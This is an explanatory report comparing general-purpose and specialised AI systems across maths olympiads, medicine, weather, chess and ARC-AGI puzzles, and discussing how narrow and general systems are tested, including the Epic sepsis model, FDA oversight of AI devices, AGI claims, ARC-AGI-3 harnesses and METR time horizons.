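| 2026 | RedNote's dots-note-3.0 and Huawei's Celia | A language model and an "AI system" | 42 each | IMO organisers, by RedNote's account |
| 2026 | Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and Axiom Math | Mostly general | 42 each | AI agents, in an investor's test |

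OpenAI's Alexander Wei, in a post that Willison quotes, credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and extra computation at test time, and denied using a "narrow, task-specific methodology". Google's model was less purely general. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes the company saying it gave Gemini a selection of good solutions and some hints on approaching IMO problems. In *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, Epoch AI sees Gemini's result as realising abilities that weaker public models had already shown that spring.

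The perfect scores of 2026 are less well confirmed than Google's result of 2025. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google's score in a statement that Dawn (2025) reproduces from the company's announcement. The 2026 reports mostly rely on the companies. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* cites Huawei and RedNote for both perfect scores, and RedNote says the organisers graded its solutions. RedNote's model is the lightest in a family of three (Chen, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, 2026), so it was probably not an expensive system built to win one contest. The other four perfect scores come from the investor Deedy Das, and Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) reports that agents based on Claude graded them.

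AI grading can be too generous. Nvidia's official entry used AI verifiers to choose its proofs. The verifiers scored the final submissions at about 32 points, but the IMO's graders gave them 30. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) traces the whole difference to two problems on which the official graders awarded only one point each. A separate panel of AI graders made the same mistake. This is a reason to trust the officially graded 30 more than the investor's 42s, though a two-point correction would not close the gap between them.

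Nvidia's entry also used a lot of compute. For each problem it began with 384 attempted proofs and judged each one 16 times, and the whole run used about 4,800 GPU-hours. Comparing it with the 2024 systems, or with RedNote's model, would require similar figures for all of them.

The harness can affect the result as much as specialised training does. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of five models on the 2026 problems, first in their developers' own coding agents and then in a shared harness. GLM 5.2's score rose from 20.7 to 32.0 points with no change to the model. GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 2.0 points, and Claude Fable 5 solved every problem in both. AI models also audited these proofs, but three former medallists reviewed the audits.

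General-purpose models also do better when they can call a specialised checker. Zhang and colleagues counted a mathematical answer only if Lean accepted the proof. With this check, a reviewer and a store of earlier results, GPT-5.6 solved 251 of 304 research-level problems, compared with 112 in the benchmark's official result for the model. It also solved all 672 problems in a collection from the Putnam, a university contest, while the specialised Seed-Prover 1.5 had solved 581. The Putnam problems date from 1963 to 2023 and their solutions are widely available, so the model had probably seen many of them in ordinary prose. GPT-5.6 also relied on Lean, which is highly specialised software, so this isn't strictly a comparison between a general system and a specialised one.

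### Medicine

Comparisons of medical and general-purpose models disagree because they control for different factors. *LiveMedBench* (2026) tested 38 language models on medical cases chosen to avoid material from their training data. GPT-5.2 scored only 39.2% but was well ahead of the best medical model. Model size probably explains much of the gap. MedGemma, a medical model with 27 billion parameters, scored 5.9%, about the same as the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash at 6.4%. *HIVMedQA* (2025) likewise found that medical models other than MedGemma did not beat general ones on questions about HIV.

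Measuring what medical training contributes requires comparing a medical model with the model it was made from. *Medmarks* (2026) makes this comparison and finds gains on most of its datasets. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025), which tests critical appraisal of scientific articles, finds mostly similar scores, with some of the original models beating their medical versions. Medical training therefore seems to help with some tasks, but usually less than switching to a much larger general model would.

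In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), practising US physicians compared whole products on real clinical questions in their own specialties, without knowing which system had written each answer. They rated OE, a specialised tool, as more accurate, more useful and better sourced than GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. An earlier study had found general-purpose systems ahead of OE on several clinical measures.

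The physicians' study is closer to how doctors use these tools, but it measured physicians' opinions of the answers rather than patient outcomes. It also compared a carefully engineered product with general models that might have done better with different prompts, as the paper acknowledges. When AI models graded the same answers, they were overconfident and their rankings often differed from the physicians', which casts some doubt on benchmarks with automated graders, such as LiveMedBench.

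### Proteins, weather and chess

The leading groups at the 2024 round of CASP, the blind contest in protein structure prediction that AlphaFold 2 won in 2020, still built on AlphaFold. Meta's ESMFold was also specialised in proteins, but its approach was closer to that of a general-purpose model. Meta trained a language model on protein sequences alone, which removed the need to search for a protein's relatives and made predictions several times faster. But on proteins from the 2020 contest, the average similarity of its predictions to the true structures was 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.85 for AlphaFold 2.

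In weather forecasting, the main competition is between specialised neural networks and specialised physics simulations. DeepMind's GraphCast (2023) beat the leading European simulation on 90% of 1,380 measures. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip, while the simulation needs hours on a supercomputer. However, GraphCast depends on decades of weather records that physics models helped to produce.

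A chatbot could not easily replace GraphCast, because of the form of the data. GraphCast divides the globe into 1,038,240 points and uses 227 values at each, such as temperature and wind at different heights. One snapshot contains about 236 million numbers, and the program needs two snapshots to start. Written as text, two snapshots would be far longer than a language model can read at once. The records are public, so developers could include them in training, but they would need to give the model a kind of input other than text.

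In chess, Goldfeder and colleagues' claim that engines far exceed Magnus Carlsen is easy to put into numbers. Chess ratings predict a player's average score per game, with a draw counting as half a point:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

- E is the weaker player's expected score.
- d is the difference between the two ratings.

Carlsen's highest rating was 2882, and the engine Stockfish is rated about 3600 on computer lists. Under the Elo formula, Carlsen would score roughly one point in every 63 games against Stockfish. In August 2025, o3 won an exhibition tournament for general-purpose language models, and Carlsen, who was commentating, estimated its playing strength at about 1200. At that rating, o3 would score about one point in a million games against Stockfish. The gap is very large, although neither figure is exact because people and engines play in separate rating pools, and newer language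 models have probably improved.

The design of language models isn't the main obstacle to playing chess well. In 2024, DeepMind trained a network of the same basic type on ten million games annotated by the chess engine Stockfish. The network could do nothing except play chess, but with only 270 million parameters and no search through future moves, it reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people.

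### Tiny networks on ARC-AGI puzzles

In 2025, a small network beat several large language models on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles meant to test general intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* (2025) introduced the network, called the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters. It starts with a draft answer and a set of numbers that serve as working notes, then repeatedly updates the notes and uses them to correct the answer, for up to 16 rounds. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports scores of 45% on the first version of the benchmark and 8% on the harder second version.

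On the first version of the ARC-AGI benchmark, DeepSeek-R1 scored about 16% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 37%. The tiny network took only a few days to train on four GPUs, and DeepSeek-R1 is nearly 100,000 times larger. However, Grok 4 had already reached about 67%, and by July 2026 ARC Prize had verified scores of around 98% for general-purpose models, in one case for $0.52 per puzzle.

The tiny network was also trained very differently. Its training included the worked examples from the puzzles it would be tested on, along with many rotated and recoloured copies, and it received a label identifying each puzzle. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that the network solved nothing when given a wrong or blank label, and that voting over 1,000 altered versions of a puzzle added about 11 percentage points to its score. Somebody has to retrain the network before it can attempt a new puzzle,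 whereas a language model can attempt one given in a prompt. The network shows how little computation a specialised system can need, but it is not a general system, even though it succeeded on a test of general intelligence.

### Conditions that favour each kind

General-purpose models have done best where much of the relevant knowledge exists as text and a program can easily check answers. Decades of olympiad problems, for example, are online with their solutions, and reinforcement learning can reward correct answers. The skills these contests require are also useful in ordinary software work, so developers of general-purpose models train heavily on such problems, which leaves less for a specialist to add.

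Specialised systems can have the advantage over general models even when answers are checkable. Chess has exact rules and an undisputed result, but a chess engine can examine millions of positions in the time a language model takes to write a sentence. When a task never changes form, engineers can build a system that does only the necessary calculations. Specialised systems also have an advantage when the important data are physical measurements in a form that general-purpose models don't take in, as in weather forecasting.

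Specialisation helps small models most. Nvidia's small programming model gained about 27 percentage points from training on code, while the large one gained only five. This matters to a hospital that wants to keep patients' records on its own computers, or a company that needs millions of cheap answers a day, because they may not need the best model if a small one does the job.

A specialist's lead over general-purpose models can be brief. OpenAI published o3's higher score within six months of o1-ioi's contest. The lead is likely to last longer if it comes from something the next general-purpose model won't have, such as private medical records or the speed of a chess engine. Even then, customers may not have to choose between the two, because a general-purpose model can call the specialist when needed.

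## How a system with one fixed task is tested

The people who test a narrow system know roughly which cases it will meet, so they can try it on a sample of them. For the program that finds diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, they would usually proceed like this:

1. State the task and the users. For example, the program decides which adults with diabetes should see an eye specialist, and nurses in ordinary clinics take the photographs.
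2. Draw a test set from the cases expected in use, such as patients who visited those clinics last year. Specialists label the photographs without seeing the program's answers.
3. Choose a metric and a minimum acceptable score before seeing any results.
4. Run the program and report how often it is wrong, with a margin of uncertainty.

Engineers keep the test set out of training, a practice called held-out testing. A large network can memorise its training photographs and score perfectly on them without recognising the disease in anyone else. Developers also shouldn't use the test set to choose between versions. Suppose a team builds twenty versions that would each find 90% of diseased patients in the long run, and tests each one on a different sample of 200 such patients. The best version will probably score about 94%, with the extra four points due to luck.

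### What a sensitivity of 90% means

Suppose the test set includes 200 patients with the disease, and the program finds 180 of them. Its sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it detects, is 90%. A different 200 patients would probably have given a slightly different figure, so testers also report an interval. The simplest formula for a 95% interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

- p is the share of diseased patients the program found, here 0.9.
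- n is the number of diseased patients in the test, here 200.
- 1.96 is the number of standard errors on either side of the average that covers 95% of a normal distribution.

The square root is about 0.021, so the interval runs from about 86% to 94%. If the 200 patients are a random sample of the diseased patients these clinics see, testers can reasonably expect the program to find between 86% and 94% of such patients in future. The 95% means that if many testers each drew a new sample and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true sensitivity.

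The share of flagged patients who are actually ill also depends on the program's specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears) and on how common the disease is. Suppose the specificity is also 90% and the 200 diseased patients were among 4,000 people tested. The program flags 180 diseased patients and 380 healthy ones, so only 32% of those it flags have the disease. In a clinic where 1% of patients have the disease, that falls to about 8%, although the program is no worse at its task.

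The interval also applies only to diseased patients as a whole. If 20 of them were under 40 and the program found 18, its sensitivity in that group is again 90%, but a method suited to small samples gives an interval of about 70% to 97%. A test of detection can't show whether the program saves anyone's sight, because that depends on what doctors and patients do next.

### The assumption that future cases resemble the test

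All of this assumes that future patients come from the same population as the test patients. Suppose the program detects 95% of advanced cases but only 70% of early ones. If 80% of the diseased patients in the test had advanced disease, the overall sensitivity is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. A screening service sees people earlier in the disease, so perhaps only 40% of its cases are advanced, and the same program would have a sensitivity of 80%, well below the interval from the test.

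Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and those it is used on. A larger test doesn't protect against it. With 20,000 diseased patients from the original clinics, the interval would be less than one percentage point wide, but the screening service's true figure would still be 80%.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an electronic health records company, released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the model's warnings over 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis.

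The Michigan researchers measured the area under the curve, which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. In an accompanying editorial, Habib (2021) compares the Michigan result of 0.63 with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic and University of Colorado Health had reported. Sensitivity was 33% and specificity 83%. In every 1,000 hospitalisations, about 70 involved sepsis, of which the model flagged 23 and missed 47. It also raised about 158 false alarms.

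Chance doesn't explain the gap, because the interval around 0.63 ran only from 0.62 to 0.64. The two sides had defined the task differently, which explains part of it. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the study's researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. That makes prediction easier but less useful, since a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already.

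*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the sepsis model produced areas under the curve from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. But performance doesn't always drop much in outside tests. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined results for Epic's model of unplanned readmissions and found an area under the curve of 0.70, close to the company's 0.73.

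Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022 and let each hospital fine-tune it on data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed this version in live use through 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. To compare the health systems, the researchers found the alert threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

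| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The second version did better than the first at every site, and its results were broadly in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. However, a hospital still couldn't rely on another's settings. With Emory's cut-off of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The reported intervals account for chance in which patients a site treated, but not for differences between sites. The interval for the area under the curve was 0.81 to 0.83 at Michigan and 0.92 to 0.93 at MetroHealth, so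 neither could be used to predict the other site's result. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at predicting sepsis that begins before a patient reaches hospital, and that it performs worse at specialist centres with more complicated patients.

Measured sensitivity also depends on which cases are counted. On Epic's advice, the study ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, and left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour. At Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases, so a sensitivity of 60% among the rest means the model caught only about 42% of all cases. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When the study instead judged each score by whether sepsis followed within four hours, sensitivity at the same cut-offs was 25% to 44%.

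Using a model can also change the cases it is tested on. The study counted a patient as septic only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt doctors to order them. The share of patients with sepsis stayed close to its earlier level at all four sites, which makes a large effect less likely. The study did not measure whether the alerts reduced deaths.

### How the FDA builds on this procedure

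The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell medical devices, including some software. A manufacturer states the device's intended use, meaning what it does and for which patients, and then supplies evidence for that use. European law has a similar concept called intended purpose.

TumorSight Risk, a breast cancer program the FDA cleared in October 2026, shows how closely the evidence can match the claim made for a system. It is intended to estimate the chance of surviving five and ten years without a recurrence, for women with one common subtype of breast cancer at stages I to IIIA. The manufacturer, SimBioSys (2026), announced that it had tested the program on 2,129 patients from four institutions, and that those rated high-risk had 3.3 times the recurrence risk of those rated low-risk. A doctor who used it for a man or for a different subtype would have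 no such evidence to rely on.

Some authorised devices have no large clinical study behind them. According to the FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*, 96% of the 1,247 AI devices on the FDA's list in July 2025 had come through the 510(k) route. A manufacturer using this route shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, and often doesn't need a new clinical trial to do so. A hospital therefore still has reason to test an authorised device on its own patients.

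Updates create another problem because evidence about one version of a program may not hold for the next. The FDA lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes what they intend to change, how they will test it, and what results they will accept. The maker of the eye-disease program might plan to retrain it for a new camera and release the update only if sensitivity on new photographs stays above 88%. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make that change without a new application. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the first such plans to 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorised them.

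By September 2026, the FDA's list had grown to 1,614 AI devices, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) reports that none of them used generative AI, which produces new text or images. However, companies sell generative health features outside the device rules. For example, MedTech Dive reports that Dexcom added personalised wellness recommendations to its glucose sensors in 2024 and said it did not need FDA review.

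### Generative devices

The FDA has not yet settled how to test generative devices. According to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), the agency acknowledged in an August 2026 discussion paper that testing has traditionally relied on a representative sample of inputs and outputs, and that the range for these devices "may be too large for such testing to be practical".

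The agency is considering an alternative modelled loosely on how doctors qualify. Manufacturers would first test a device on benchmarks of the abilities it needs, then confirm that it works in realistic clinical conditions. Much of the older procedure would remain. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that manufacturers would set the scope of the tests, the scoring rules and the acceptance criteria in advance. The clinical step might involve running the device on past patients' data, or alongside doctors without letting it affect care. Riskier devices could need more evidence. Risk would depend on how far the device directs or takes action and how much harm a wrong answer could do.

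The comparison with doctors is imperfect because language models' abilities are much more uneven. A medical exam covers only a small sample of medicine, but examiners can assume that a student who diagnoses a difficult case correctly also knows the basics. A model's good score on difficult cases is weaker evidence that it can handle easy ones. Clinical confirmation would catch some failures on easy cases, but probably not the rare ones. The FDA is also asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Patients would get devices sooner, but some would be the first to encounter a device's mistakes.

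The manufacturer would have to test the finished device, even if another company supplied the general-purpose model inside it. The tests would then cover a specific product, but the supplier may update its model without the manufacturer's involvement. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* reports that the FDA asks about such updates, and that the manufacturer could rerun the original benchmarks on a modified device under a change plan.

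None of this is policy yet. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reported in November that patients, doctors and companies had submitted hundreds of comments, and Covington thinks formal policy could take months or years. The FDA has given several generative products a "breakthrough" designation, including two that draft reports on chest X-rays. The designation is meant to help with development and review but does not permit a company to sell the product, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

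### A general-purpose model has no single population of cases

The standard procedure can also test a system that looks for many things. In November 2026, a2z Radiology AI announced that its software for reading CT scans had received European certification, though it is not FDA-cleared. The software looks for 182 findings, from bleeding around the brain to bowel obstruction, and the company says it tested each one separately against criteria set in advance. Testing so many findings takes a lot of labelled scans, and about nine of the 182 separate 95% intervals would be expected to miss the true value by chance. But the procedure still works, because somebody can list the findings and sample the adults who have these scans.

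Nobody can test a general-purpose model this way, because its users might ask about a tax form, a rash or a sonnet, and they keep finding new uses after its release. The developer could measure how often the model was right in a random sample of last month's conversations, but the result would be an average over largely unrelated tasks. If one conversation in 10,000 were about drug doses, a sample of 100,000 would include only about ten of them. Nine correct answers out of ten would give a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 98%, which is too wide to be useful to a hospital.

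The developer could collect more questions about drug doses to test that one task well. But an overall score would still depend on the choice and weighting of tasks, which a confidence interval does not account for.

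## How generality is tested

Nobody can draw a random sample of everything people might ask a general-purpose model to do, so anyone measuring generality has to choose some tasks and argue that they represent the rest. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that no finite set of tasks can do this. Their title comes from a Sesame Street picture book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. He passes through rooms of things found on walls and of carrots, then opens a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

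Raji and colleagues think that influential benchmarks are too limited to measure general ability. Researchers treated progress on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as progress in computer vision generally. But over a hundred of the 1,000 categories in its best-known version are dog breeds, so a program can raise its score by getting better at telling breeds apart. Raji and colleagues want researchers to keep using benchmarks, but to use each one to measure a stated task and to check broader claims in other ways, such as audits and error analysis.

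Intelligence tests for people cover only a few tasks, but they are informative because people who do well on some mental tasks tend to do well on others. Testers can't assume the same of software, since a program can play chess well without being able to read French. Every measure of generality therefore needs its own evidence that performance on the tasks it includes predicts performance on those it leaves out.

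This became a practical problem in September 2026. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the start of an "AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days later, Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Both also had a commercial interest in the claim, which is a reason to check it but doesn't make it false. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Huang's post mentioned the 100,000 Nvidia chips used in training, and TechSpot (2026) notes that he had made the same claim before.

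### Averages over human abilities

One response to Raji and colleagues is to take the list of tasks from psychology. Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors did this in October 2025 to compare AI with a well-educated adult. They scored models from 0 to 100 on ten abilities, including mathematics, reading and writing, hearing and the storage of long-term memories, and took the average. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) reports that they gave GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 58%.

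An average lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Suppose one system scores 70 on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth, while another scores 63 on all ten. Both average 63. But if the first system's missing ability is memory, it can't do any job that requires remembering what happened yesterday. Fourati therefore uses a family of averages that penalise imbalance to different degrees:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

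- sᵢ is the system's score on ability i, and n is the number of abilities.
- p determines how far strengths can offset weaknesses. The lower p is, the more the weakest scores matter.
- p = 1 gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores together and takes the nth root. p = −1 gives the harmonic mean, which is stricter still.

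The geometric mean is still 63 for the balanced system but 0 for the system with a zero. Fourati's overall measure averages Mₚ over every p from −1 to 1. GPT-4 scores 7% on this measure and GPT-5 scores 24%.

These figures depend heavily on how the formula handles zeros. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, so its geometric mean should be zero. Fourati reports 16 because the calculation replaces every zero with a tiny positive number so that the formula still works. A replacement a thousand times larger would still be far below 1%, but it would double GPT-5's geometric mean. Fourati also considers a hypothetical model that scores 30 for memory storage and the same as GPT-5 on everything else. Its ordinary average would be only three points higher, at 61, but its geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 55.

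Versions of GPT-5 scored 10% to 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Fourati supports the stricter measure by noting that its score for GPT-5, 24%, is closer to that range than 58% is. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests have no common scale. Easier puzzles would have produced higher scores without any change in the model.

A more basic objection to penalising every gap is that it would give a profoundly deaf person a geometric mean of zero, because hearing is one of the ten abilities. Nobody would conclude that this person lacked general intelligence. A missing ability limits only the tasks that need it, and some of those can be done another way. Fourati is right that an ordinary average can hide a serious gap, but how serious a gap is depends on the work someone wants done.

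Companies that rank models also rely on averages. Artificial Analysis combines many benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 61 on it at launch, the same as the model it replaced and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. This average alone gave little reason to announce AGI in September 2026.

### Google DeepMind's profiles

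Another option is to keep the scores separate. Burnell and colleagues proposed a framework in March 2026 that gives a system one result for each of ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several of these at once.

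In the assessment, testers first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that developers can't train on them, and an independent party should audit the tasks and results. Testers then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Finally, they calculate the percentage of these adults that the system outperforms on each faculty.

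Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations, while one below the median on any of them would probably struggle in some. Being above the median on all ten is a demanding standard. If people's scores on the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. Human abilities are positively correlated, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a normal distribution, only one person in 11 would meet it. A machine could therefore fall short of this standard and still be as general as most of the people it is compared with.

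The larger problem is that many of the tests didn't exist when the framework appeared. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing benchmarks, and thought many of the good ones were unreliable because their questions were public. Google offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five abilities they considered least well covered: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. OpenAI's launch results for Astra mostly covered other skills, such as mathematics, programming and computer use.

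A hospital couldn't rely on a complete profile alone to decide whether to use a model. Burnell and colleagues say that anyone deploying a system must also test it on the work it will do. They add that a profile covers what a system can do but not what it tends to do, such as how readily it takes risks.

### ARC-AGI-3 and unfamiliar games

If generality is mainly the ability to learn, testers can use tasks that nobody has prepared the system for. ARC Prize, a foundation that grew out of François Chollet's work on skill-acquisition efficiency, takes this approach. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A player must explore, work out the rules and the goal, then plan how to win. The games require no language or specialist knowledge.

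ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public and recorded how many actions they took. It scores an AI system by comparing its number of actions with this human baseline, so a system that finishes a level by trying everything gets a low score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that humans can solve every game, though not that a typical person would score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the records of play that the average human tester scored 48%.

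Scores rose quickly during 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%. The table shows later results, some on games anyone can play and others on a semi-private set.

| Player | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Standard | Semi-private | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% |
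| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's, with two memory settings on | Public | 38.3% |
| Average human tester | None | Public | About 48%, by OpenAI's estimate |

At launch, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW, which had made the same comparison, later explained that the two figures came from different harnesses and that the fair comparison was Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%. This is still a very large improvement. TNW also reports that Claude Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia, so even a perfect result doesn't separate Astra from its competitors.

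### What the gap between the harnesses means

The two harnesses differ mainly in how much of the model's earlier work they keep available to it. OpenAI found that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, keeping only its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI's own settings preserve the reasoning and summarise a long conversation instead of dropping the oldest part. With Sol, these settings nearly tripled the score and cut the text the model produced to a sixth.

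In the standard harness, Astra seems to have struggled mainly with keeping track of the game rather than understanding it. With the Provider Adapter, it scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting. In the standard harness, it scored 35.2% at that setting and 17.5% at the next one up, so more reasoning didn't always help when the model had to decide what to write down. The 99.9% run with the adapter also cost less, at about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run in the standard harness.

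Either number can reasonably be used. ARC Prize prefers the standard harness for comparing models because it gives every company's model the same simple interface, and it thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed by keeping its own notes. But the people who set the human baseline didn't lose their train of thought after each move, so in this respect the adapter is closer to the conditions they played under. Its general features are also available to any developer, and nobody designed them for these games. The higher number is probably more useful to a customer who wants to know what Astra can do, while a claim about the model apart from its software should rest on the lower one.

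ARC Prize tested Astra with the adapter at six reasoning settings, and all six scores were between 96.7% and 99.9%, so OpenAI's choice of the best run made little difference to the score. Its choice of which harness to headline mattered more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says the model "saturates" the benchmark without giving the lower figure alongside that claim.

### Whether the games measure generality

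Astra also learned the games with little experience. With the adapter, it needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI, but concedes that Astra has surpassed humans by this measure.

Chollet's definition of intelligence also takes into account what a system already knew. The benchmark's games leave out specialist knowledge, but the benchmark can't control what a system learned before playing them. Astra had trained on far more text and code than anyone could read in a lifetime, and developers can practise on the public games or build similar ones. Its score therefore shows that it learns efficiently now, which is what matters to someone who wants to give it an unfamiliar task, but not that the whole process of making it was efficient.

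ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated the caution after testing Astra, saying it was "not claiming that it is AGI". The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, while a person who starts a business has neither. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher quoted by Information Age (2026), says the benchmark measures fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency, which are only part of what people mean by AGI. He thinks the word "general" probably means "there will never be a single test".

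These cautions are right, but the result still matters because an unfamiliar game is much better evidence of generality than another exam question. A model can't pass it by recalling the answer. ARC Prize itself calls Astra a step change in what frontier models can do.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and records which ones the model completes. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The standard way to estimate it is to fit a curve of this form:

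P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

- P is the probability that the model completes a task.
- t is the time that the task takes a skilled person.
- h is the model's 50% time horizon.
- b determines how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer.

If h is 4 hours and b is 1, the model has a 50% chance of completing a 4-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a 1-hour task. The model may finish a 4-hour task in minutes, but it fails half the time, so a 4-hour horizon doesn't mean that it can replace someone for half a day.

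Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the original plot showed horizons doubling every four months. As models improved, the tasks became too easy for them, and by May 2026 METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the suite it was using. To estimate a model's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, testers need enough tasks that it fails. METR had few very long tasks because somebody has to write each one and skilled people have to spend days completing it.

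Suppose a suite has only five tasks of about 16 hours, and a model passes three of them. With b at 1, its estimated horizon is 24 hours. If the model passes one more, the estimate rises to 64 hours, and if it passes all five, the estimate has no upper limit. At one doubling every four months, a single lucky run can therefore raise the estimate by as much as nearly six months of progress would.

Human time is also an uneven measure of how difficult tasks are for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for AI hardly rose with human time. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though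 both are tenfold increases. Outside that range the relationship was close to what METR had assumed, so the finding casts more doubt on the early part of the trend than on the recent part.

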